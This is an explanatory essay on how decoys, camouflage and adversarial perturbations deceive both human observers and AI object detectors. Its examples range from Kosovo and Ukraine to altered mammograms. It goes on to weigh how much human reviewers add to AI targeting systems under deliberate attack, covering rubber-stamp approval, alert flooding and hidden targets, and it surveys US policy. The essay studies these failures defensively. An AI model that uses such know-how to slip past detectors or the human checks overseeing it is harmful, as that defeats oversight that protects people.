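Russian soldiers who disguised an army truck as a civilian dump truck were using a kind of deception much older than machine vision. Armies also do the reverse and build decoys, dummy targets meant to pass for real ones. Decoys drew bombs in Kosovo in 1999 and cruise missiles in Ukraine in 2022, although the numbers are uncertain in both cases. Some attackers may have suspected a dummy and fired anyway, because firing at a doubtful target is sometimes sensible.

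### What pilots saw over Kosovo

NATO had no troops in Kosovo to find the Serbian army's tanks and guns, so pilots of the A-10, a slow US attack aircraft, searched for them from the air and guided other aircraft to them. Haun (2003) describes the search from experience in *A-10 FACs over Kosovo*. The pilots knew that the Serbs had set out dozens of dummy tanks and guns.

To avoid shoulder-fired missiles, the pilots mostly stayed at 15,000 feet, or about 4,600 metres. They searched with the naked eye, looking at one spot for three or four seconds before moving to the next, and used binoculars only once they had found a possible target. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. Looking straight down from that height, this corresponds to details on the ground of

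4,600 m × tan(1/60°) ≈ 1.3 m.

With the 12-times binoculars mentioned in the 2003 article, the smallest visible detail shrinks to about 11 centimetres in perfect conditions. That resolution fits Haun's report that a skilled pilot could tell a tank from an armoured personnel carrier, but it is too coarse to show whether a gun barrel is steel or wood.

The pilots therefore relied on the surroundings. A tank in the middle of a field in broad daylight was probably a dummy, especially if no fresh tracks led to it. The surroundings also helped them find real tanks. Local farmers usually left several large hay bales in a field, so a field with only one or two was worth a closer look, because a gun barrel might be sticking out of the straw.

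Pilots also mistook real guns for dummies. One found ten artillery pieces, assumed they were decoys, and had British Harriers drop a single bomb on one. Ammunition stored nearby blew up, and the aircraft returned to attack the rest. Dummies can evidently protect real weapons by making observers doubt that the weapons are real, even if nobody bombs the dummies.

### Bombing a target that might be fake

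According to Haun, the simplest way to identify a decoy was to blow it up and see whether anything was left. Haun (2019), in *Attacking Fielded Forces*, defends this approach. When targets are rare and bombs plentiful, wasting a few bombs costs less than letting a real tank escape. If p is the probability that the target is real, V the value of destroying a real one and C the cost of the weapon, an attack is worthwhile when

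p × V > C.

If destroying a tank is worth ten missiles, a pilot should fire whenever the chance that a target is a real tank exceeds 10%. A pilot who follows this rule will hit many dummies without believing that any of them are real.

The rule leaves out the harm done when the target is neither a tank nor a dummy. On 12 May 1999, Haun saw a long metal barn in a village where intelligence had reported tanks. Muddy tracks led to the barn from freshly dug earth banks like those that sheltered Serbian tanks elsewhere. He got permission to attack, bombed the barn, and believed for over a decade that the strike had succeeded.

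Haun learned on a visit in 2010 that Serbian tanks had used the barn but had left the day before the attack. The owners had then moved in their tractor, car and 60 sheep. They were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit, and they survived. Nobody had planned a deception, and every clue was genuine.

### How many dummies NATO hit

*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) gives the results of NATO's postwar investigation into 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air.

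| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Destroyed vehicle found at the site | 26 |
| Hit confirmed by other evidence | 67 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Duplicate report of another strike | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |

NATO counted 25 decoys across all target types. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nine Myths About Kosovo* (2000) compares this with 974 confirmed hits on real equipment and concludes that decoys hardly mattered. It also quotes Robert Scales, then head of the US Army War College, who took the opposite view that the dummies "proved effective at spoofing aerial observers and image interpreters". Both sides had a stake in the question because it bore on whether air forces can defeat an army without ground troops.

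The 25 is best read as a minimum. The ground survey took place in July, weeks or months after the strikes, and a flimsy dummy may leave little to find. On the extreme assumption that all 60 unconfirmed strikes in the table hit dummies, the decoys' share would rise from 5% to 38%. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) describes the same 60 as probable hits on real vehicles. But NATO accepted cockpit video as confirmation, so a video of a bomb hitting a good dummy might also have been counted as a confirmed hit on a real vehicle.

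The number of real tanks destroyed is just as uncertain. The Pentagon first estimated 120, NATO later settled on 93, and a Serbian general admitted to 13. Newsweek reported 14, based on the ground survey, which found 26 wrecks: 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. The main dispute is therefore over the 67 strikes that left no wreck.

NATO's explanation was that the Serbs had towed the damaged vehicles away. RAND's *Disjointed War* (2002) casts doubt on this, because the survey team found no drag marks and the Serbs had few vehicles that could move a tank. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), by a consultant to the US Air Force, counts about a hundred such transporters. Villagers told Haun in 2010 that Serbs or peacekeepers had removed several vehicles hit near their homes. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations showed only nine fewer tanks after the war than before, but 14 wrecks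 were found, so the declarations can't be an exact record of losses.

A strike with no wreck at the site may have hit a dummy, missed, or damaged a tank that later left. The surviving evidence is often not enough to tell these cases apart, so nobody can say how well the decoys worked.

### Wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine began using HIMARS, a truck-mounted US rocket launcher, to hit Russian depots and headquarters up to 50 miles away. Russia's defence minister told his generals to make destroying such weapons a priority, and Ukraine responded by building wooden copies of the launcher.

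Russian drones filmed the decoy launchers and sent their locations to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at the decoys, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald in August 2022. A decoy could be indistinguishable from a real launcher through a drone's camera. The officials interviewed did not say how long the drone crews watched, but the crews were looking for launchers, and one Ukrainian official compared finding a battery to spotting a "VIP target".

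The same official said that the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles within a few weeks and that Ukraine was building more. The figure comes from an anonymous source on the side that benefited, although the newspaper saw photographs of the decoys. A success rate can't be calculated from the report, which omits the number of decoys built and the number that Russian crews saw but ignored.

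Russia's claims offer some indirect support. A US diplomat said Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent, and the Pentagon said all 16 were accounted for. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought Russian forces might have been hitting decoys and reporting them as real launchers. But the Russian military also tends to exaggerate, so false claims alone don't prove that anyone mistook a wooden decoy for a real launcher.

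### A toothbrush four times too large

Expectation helped the wooden launchers pass as real, and it can also make people miss things in plain view. *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* (Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with 60 students and 42 computer-generated scenes. Each student read the name of an object, such as "toothbrush", then had one second to search a scene and report whether the object was there. The object was present half the time. The students could move their eyes freely, and a tracker recorded where they looked.

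In a third of the scenes that contained the target, it was three to four times too large for its surroundings. In another third it was the normal size. In the rest, which served as a control, the researchers enlarged the whole scene so that the target filled as much of the screen as the giant one but still matched its surroundings.

For the 30 objects that other people could readily name when the objects were shown alone, the students missed 29% of the giant targets and 16% of the normal ones. They found nearly all the targets in the control scenes, so the misses came from the mismatch with the scene rather than the size on the screen. Across all 42 objects, even when the students' gaze landed on the target, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones.

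Eckstein and colleagues think this is a side effect of the brain's useful habit of favouring objects of a likely size, which lets it quickly dismiss everything else. To see how this could work, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds that a normal-sized object by the sink is a toothbrush are 1 to 1, and that a toothbrush-like shape multiplies the odds by 20, raising them to 20 to 1. If the odds for a giant object start at 1 to 100, the same shape raises them only to 1 to 5, and the observer rejects a real toothbrush.

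The researchers also tested three detectors, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, on 12 of the same scenes and 31 new ones. Making the target too large did not lower the probability that the detectors assigned to it. Faster R-CNN gave a 50% probability that a computer keyboard near someone's hand was a mobile phone, although the keyboard was five times the size of the hand. People rarely made such mistakes. The researchers chose these pictures because the network had failed on them, so the pictures illustrate the weakness but don't show how common it is.

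The result doesn't apply directly to trained analysts. The students had one second and no warning that some objects would be the wrong size, and the difference shrank in the last block of seven trials. People who know a trick is possible can adjust, as the A-10 pilots did with hay bales.

Other comparisons also suggest that people and detectors fail on different scenes. In *Ultra-rapid object categorization in real-world scenes with top-down manipulations* (2019), Faster R-CNN got all five of the pictures that people recognised least often in very brief views right. Detectors also found every target in the artificial search displays of *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* (2022), however many other objects were present. *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations* (2019) found that people did better in ordinary scenes. They were right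 93% of the time when they had to find cars or people quickly, compared with 77% to 88% for two networks. All these networks are much older than the models of 2026, so the gap may have changed.

### Wrong about the picture or wrong about the world

Someone who says that a drone's picture of a wooden HIMARS looks like a rocket launcher has described the picture correctly. They are mistaken only if they conclude that the launcher is real. With the altered panda, the network misclassifies the picture itself, which still shows a panda.

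The difference is clearer when written as odds. For an observer who has to decide whether a launcher is real,

odds that it is real = [P(picture | real) ÷ P(picture | dummy)] × (real launchers on view ÷ dummies on view).

The term in square brackets is the probability that a real launcher would produce this picture, divided by the probability that a dummy would. If the dummy is perfect, the two probabilities are equal and the term is 1. With 16 real launchers and 48 perfect dummies on view, the odds that any one of them is real are 1 to 3. Neither a person nor a machine can improve those odds by studying the picture for longer. In practice the odds are probably worse, because crews hide real launchers and leave dummies where drones will see them.

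After a perturbation, most of what a person can see in the picture still favours "panda", but the network gives great weight to faint statistical patterns that people almost ignore. Better training can reduce that error, but it can't extract information that a picture doesn't contain.

Decoys and ordinary camouflage rely on what an observer knows about the world. A dummy tank has a tank's shape and size, and a hay bale belongs in a field. The Serbs also moved troops in white buses because they knew that NATO pilots would not attack civilian vehicles. A pilot who saw one of these buses correctly recognized it as a bus but wrongly assumed that it carried civilians.

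Few real dummies are perfect copies, so their success still depends partly on how the observer recognizes objects. Builders copy the features that people check, especially overall shape. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports that the networks of that time relied on other features. Such a network might reject a well-shaped dummy because its surface looks like wood, or accept a crude one that would not fool a pilot.

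### Adding heat and radar

A second sensor can supply evidence that a photograph lacks. Suppose a real launcher is ten times as likely as a dummy to show a warm engine. If a thermal camera detects one, the odds that the launcher in the example above is real rise from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%. This helps people and software equally, as long as both can use the thermal picture. But a parked launcher may be cold, and the enemy can put a heater in a dummy.

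A powerful sensor can fail to collect the information needed to identify a target. Over Kosovo, a US surveillance aircraft tracked hundreds of moving vehicles, but according to Haun, its radar could not distinguish a tank from a tractor pulling a trailer full of refugees. On 8 April 1999, its crew reported a convoy of 50 vehicles, and Haun saw that they were carrying refugees. The crew then told him that a Predator drone's video camera had shown three armoured vehicles. Haun found them and destroyed a self-propelled gun, and witnesses confirmed this 11 years later. Radar and video together were more useful than radar alone, but people still had to identify the vehicles.

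These missions did not test whether software can tell dummies from real vehicles. The Ukrainian defence ministry has described software that it says can do this, but gave no error rate. Software could plausibly search better than an A-10 pilot, who has to divide attention between a few spots on the ground and missiles coming from below. It is less certain that software would be better at judging what it finds. The pilots identified dummies by noticing that tracks were missing or that a vehicle was parked in an implausible place, and a detector that only labels vehicles would use neither clue.

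Moving decoys could remove some of those clues. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations. Unlike a wooden tank, an uncrewed ground vehicle leaves fresh tracks and gives off heat. It would also have to look right and behave plausibly in its surroundings to fool a person, although it might only need to produce a high enough score to fool a detector. The printed toaster patch, which beat a picture of a real toaster, suggests that a close resemblance isn't always necessary for that. A decoy has to fool both the software and the operators if the enemy uses software to search for targets and people to approve strikes.

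## What a human reviewer adds against deliberate deception

The usual argument for a human reviewer, a person who must check a system's output before anyone acts on it, is that an enemy then has to fool two observers instead of one. Because the person and the software are built differently, a trick that works on one will often fail on the other. Much of the evidence supports this. Perturbations that defeat a network almost completely shift people's answers by only a few percentage points, and people can still see someone whose patterned shirt hides them from a detector. But the protection depends on how the person and the software divide the work, and an enemy can choose an attack that suits that division.

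### How much a second observer could help

An invented example gives a sense of the possible benefit. Suppose an attack makes software mistake a harmless truck for a rocket launcher 80% of the time, and a person who looks at the same picture makes that mistake 5% of the time. If the two judge independently, both fail in

0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

of cases, compared with 80% for the software alone.

Now suppose the reviewer simply accepts the software's answer in 30% of cases and looks properly in the other 70%. Both then fail in

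0.80 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

of cases. Nearly all of this comes from the pictures that the reviewer didn't really check. A reviewer with perfect judgement who still accepted 30% of the answers unchecked would only bring the figure down to 24%, while one with the original 5% error rate who accepted 15% of them would bring it down to about 15%. How often the reviewer really looks can therefore matter more than how well the reviewer sees.

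### Hidden targets

The calculation assumes that the picture reaches the reviewer. If paint or a printed pattern keeps a launcher below the detector's confidence threshold, someone who checks only the alerts has nothing to check. Such a reviewer can't reduce the number of missed targets and may slightly increase it by rejecting genuine alerts. If the attack hides a real launcher 80% of the time and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of genuine alerts, the launcher escapes in

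0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 81%

of cases, one point more than with no reviewer at all.

A person watching all the video would find many of these launchers, but armies bought the software because they don't have enough people to do that. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), the Pentagon started in 2017 Project Maven, its best-known programme for finding objects in drone footage, because drones were producing video faster than analysts could process it.

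A cheaper safeguard is to have people watch a random sample of the clips in which the software found nothing. Suppose they watch 5% of them, and 100 disguised trucks drive past, each in a different clip. About 95 of the trucks will get through unseen, but the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

One obvious truck in a clip marked "empty" could be enough to expose the trick. Engineers could then retrain the detector, and commanders could assign more people to that road. Checking a sample of clips is much less useful against a disguise that the enemy uses only once. IQT noted that patches in overhead images are easy to detect, so a second program could also look for them and send anything suspicious to a person.

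### False targets

A reviewer is most useful when an attack makes something harmless look like a target to the software. The alert goes straight to the reviewer, who can still see a farm truck in the picture even though the software has labelled it "rocket launcher". *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about medical scans. If faint noise makes an AI system give the wrong diagnosis, a specialist may easily catch the error because the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis looks unchanged.

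Human review works only if the reviewer sees the raw picture. A symbol on a map or a label with a confidence score repeats the software's mistake and provides nothing to check it against. A tightly cropped picture is better, but it may leave out the barn and the plough that would identify the truck. If the resolution is so low that the truck is a blurred rectangle, the reviewer can't tell what it is and may rely on the label.

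The reviewer also needs time, which an enemy can use up. A reviewer who gets 60 alerts an hour has a minute for each. If the enemy sets off another 540 an hour, that falls to six seconds. With a minute, the reviewer might have recognised any one of the false alerts, but now has to hurry through the real ones as well.

False alerts can also damage trust in the system. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research that found people often hesitate to use an AI system after seeing it make just a few conspicuous errors. The paper describes this as a limit on the attacker, who can't influence people through a system they have stopped using. On a battlefield, however, the enemy may benefit from the loss of trust, because real launchers are safer if reviewers begin to dismiss alerts.

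### Decoys that fool both observers

The wooden rocket launchers in Ukraine undermine the argument for a second observer in another way, because even the raw picture looks like a launcher. The software and the person are then likely to make the same mistake for the same reason, so multiplying their separate error rates gives the wrong answer. The 5% in the example should instead be the chance that a decoy that has fooled the software also fools the person. For a near-perfect copy, that chance is close to 100%, so both fail almost 80% of the time.

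A reviewer can still help by using information the software doesn't have, as the A-10 pilots did over Kosovo. An analyst might know that a launcher was somewhere else an hour earlier, or ask for a thermal image or an intercepted radio message.

### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Pittsburgh and elsewhere, tested experts on altered pictures from their own field. They trained an AI system to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They then altered mammograms using generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make fake pictures and another learns to detect them. The alterations added cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and removed it from others.

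The AI system had correctly diagnosed 363 of the original test images. The altered versions fooled it on 251 of these, or 69.1%. Removing a cancer fooled it on 42 of 44 images, and inserting one fooled it on 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then examined 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled each as real, not real or uncertain. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side, with a third picture showing the difference. They then took a similar test with new images.

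| Reader | Years of experience | Altered images spotted | Real images recognised as real | Altered images spotted after teaching | Real images recognised after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The results for altered images can only be interpreted alongside those for real images. Reader 5 spotted 44% of the altered images but also failed to recognise 39% of the real ones as real, which is little better than guessing. Reader 4 did best on the altered images and was the fastest, at about 7 seconds per image, while Reader 5 was the slowest, at about 19 seconds.

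Only Reader 3 clearly improved after the teaching, though Zhou and colleagues consider it promising, at least for the more experienced readers. Reader 2 correctly identified 14 percentage points more of the altered images but 16 points fewer of the real ones, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious rather than more skilled.

If the AI system and the readers made unrelated mistakes, an altered image would get past both in 0.691 × 0.29 ≈ 20% of cases with the best reader and 0.691 × 0.71 ≈ 49% with the worst. Both are far above the 4% in the invented example. The true figures could be higher, because the most convincing fakes may fool both the AI system and the reader.

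These alterations changed what the pictures showed, so they were closer to good decoys than to faint perturbations. The radiologists judged only whether an image was real, without making a diagnosis or seeing the AI system's answer, so the experiment didn't test how well they would have worked with the system. They also lacked the patient's history and earlier scans, which radiologists normally have and could use to spot a fake.

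The test was easier than real life in one respect, because half of the images were altered. If only 100 images in a set of 10,000 were altered, Reader 4 would flag 71 of them, but also about 590 real images. Only about one in nine flagged images would actually be altered. A reviewer looking for rare deceptions needs a very low false alarm rate, or a quick way to check each flagged image.

### When people see the software's answer

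Few experiments test people and AI systems together under attack. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors, though their search relied partly on automatic filtering and may have missed some. Most studies that include people test them separately from the model, as Google's did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some of the closest military evidence, although no enemy attacked the system in the experiment. The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds per task to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice was described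 as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

When the AI advice was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. These figures understate the influence of bad advice because they evidently include people who had already made the same mistake and so could not switch to it. In untimed practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If they did as well in the test as in practice, the wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

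If those rates replace the invented 30% in the earlier example, the two observers would both fail about 12% of the time with a cadet as reviewer and 31% with a member of the public. These figures are rough because people probably did worse under time pressure than they would in practice, and an enemy would choose which pictures to attack instead of causing errors at random.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, versus 4.6% for one still being tested). This is sensible when the advice hasn't been manipulated, but an enemy who finds a weakness in a well-tested system will also face a reviewer who is more inclined to trust it.

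It probably helped the participants that they committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator who waits for a red square to appear on a drone's video sees the software's answer first. Asking reviewers for their own identification before showing them the label would keep the two judgements more independent, though it would take longer.

Trained analysts may rely on AI less than the 30% in the example suggests. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of over-reliance on AI advice. Evidence of over-reliance was much weaker in the three studies where experts did a task from their own work. All four studies that found no over-reliance also tested experts on suitable tasks. Many participants in the other studies were paid online workers with little reason to check the advice carefully.

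### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known figure for how long a human reviewer spends on each target comes from the war in Gaza. Longreads (2024) summarises journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants. One source said human personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The investigation drew on the testimony of six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University's Intimacies of Remote Warfare.

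The IDF (2024) disputes this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database for organising existing intelligence and says analysts can't use it as the sole basis for identifying a target. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They read later Washington Post reporting as showing that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure is therefore one officer's disputed account of the early part of the war, not a measured average.

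US figures are often even harder to interpret. Stanley (2026), speaking for the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress that its systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Those timelines cover the whole process, including the search for information, and don't show how long anyone looked at a picture.

Just Security cites reports that the US selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. At a thousand targets a day, a single reviewer would have 86 seconds for each, while ten reviewers working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes. Without the number of reviewers, the pace can't show whether the checks were careful.

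A reviewer who spends even 20 seconds on a picture sees it for more than 300 times as long as the 63 milliseconds allowed in Google's brief-viewing experiment, and can also look at several parts of it and zoom in. Veerabadran and colleagues say that under ordinary viewing conditions, the main content of a picture influences people's answers so strongly that they ignore the perturbation. The error rates from the brief experiment would therefore overstate how often a faint perturbation changes what a reviewer sees.

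The results of Google's experiment could make a rushed review look safer than it is. Participants never saw a machine's answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people accept one without checking. Nor did they have to compare the picture with other intelligence, which a reviewer needs to do to expose a good decoy. A reviewer can easily recognise a truck in twenty seconds but has very little time to find out whether it is a wooden decoy. Lavender's reviewers were checking intelligence about people, which has little in common with naming an animal in a photograph.

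Time pressure probably harms targeting mainly by discouraging these checks. Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people on tight deadlines tended to follow the AI system, while those with more time could verify its suggestions and were more accurate. The results from the mammogram readers, who averaged 7 to 19 seconds per image, show that extra time with the same picture may not help.

### Real judgement or a rubber stamp?

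People who rely on human judgement usually point to who makes the decision. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*, Rob Wittman, a Republican member of the House Armed Services Committee, expressed confidence that a human is in the loop during US strikes. According to the IDF statement, an analyst must independently examine the basis for the software's suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

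Several layers of human review could be good protection against deception, since a reviewer who checks the sources behind a suggestion might expose a decoy as well as a false label. But the layers help only if each person checks the sources independently. If the officer and the commander see only the analyst's summary, a decoy that fools the analyst can fool them too.

Critics argue that approval can become a formality. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes Renic and Schwarz, who wrote of the practices reported in Gaza that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 argued more broadly that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

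Wittman and the IDF often describe who has authority, while the critics describe how people use it under pressure. An army can require an independent check and still have reviewers who accept 30% of the software's answers without one. The West Point results give some support to relying on trained people, since cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did. But the cadets had only one simple task, and the results don't establish that training caused the difference.

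An army could test how well reviewers protect against altered pictures and decoys by secretly adding some to the alerts during exercises and recording the share that reviewers approve. A high rejection rate in normal work would be weaker evidence of protection, because reviewers might be rejecting obvious software errors and still approving the enemy's best fakes.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It lists decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures among possible causes of weapon failure. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. The previous version used the stronger word "ensure" (Scharre, 2023).

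The directive also requires weapons with AI to be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, which would matter if an enemy began painting stripes on its trucks. The military services must train operators to understand a system's limits, including those that enemy action might cause. An autonomous weapon that has passed its senior review may need another if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects change substantially.

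That senior review doesn't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The software in such a weapon may still find possible targets, rank them and show them to the operator. These weapons must be tested, but the directive treats the operator's choice as a reason for less scrutiny by senior officials. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the operator to see the raw picture. An operator who approves labels on a map could therefore count as having selected the target.

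The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover an unarmed surveillance drone and may not cover software that only draws up target lists. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, and lawmakers want to limit the use of AI in target selection. War on the Rocks has pointed out that the directive doesn't always require a person to approve an attack.

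Tsotniashvili argues in Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress can't stay silent, because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without Congress's approval.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June 2026 would put much of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could help investigators recognise a trick the enemy had used in several places. The bill would also put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that systems work against adaptive adversaries, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

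Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls for a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds could be enough for an operator with a clear image to notice that a supposed launcher is a farm truck, but it would rarely be enough to investigate a good decoy.

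Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, except in missile defence. This could help against decoys if the source provided new information, such as a report from someone on the ground. If a second look at the same drone video counted as a non-AI source, a wooden launcher that fooled the software could pass the check too. The requirement would not help find a real launcher that the software had failed to flag, because it applies only after the software has produced a target.
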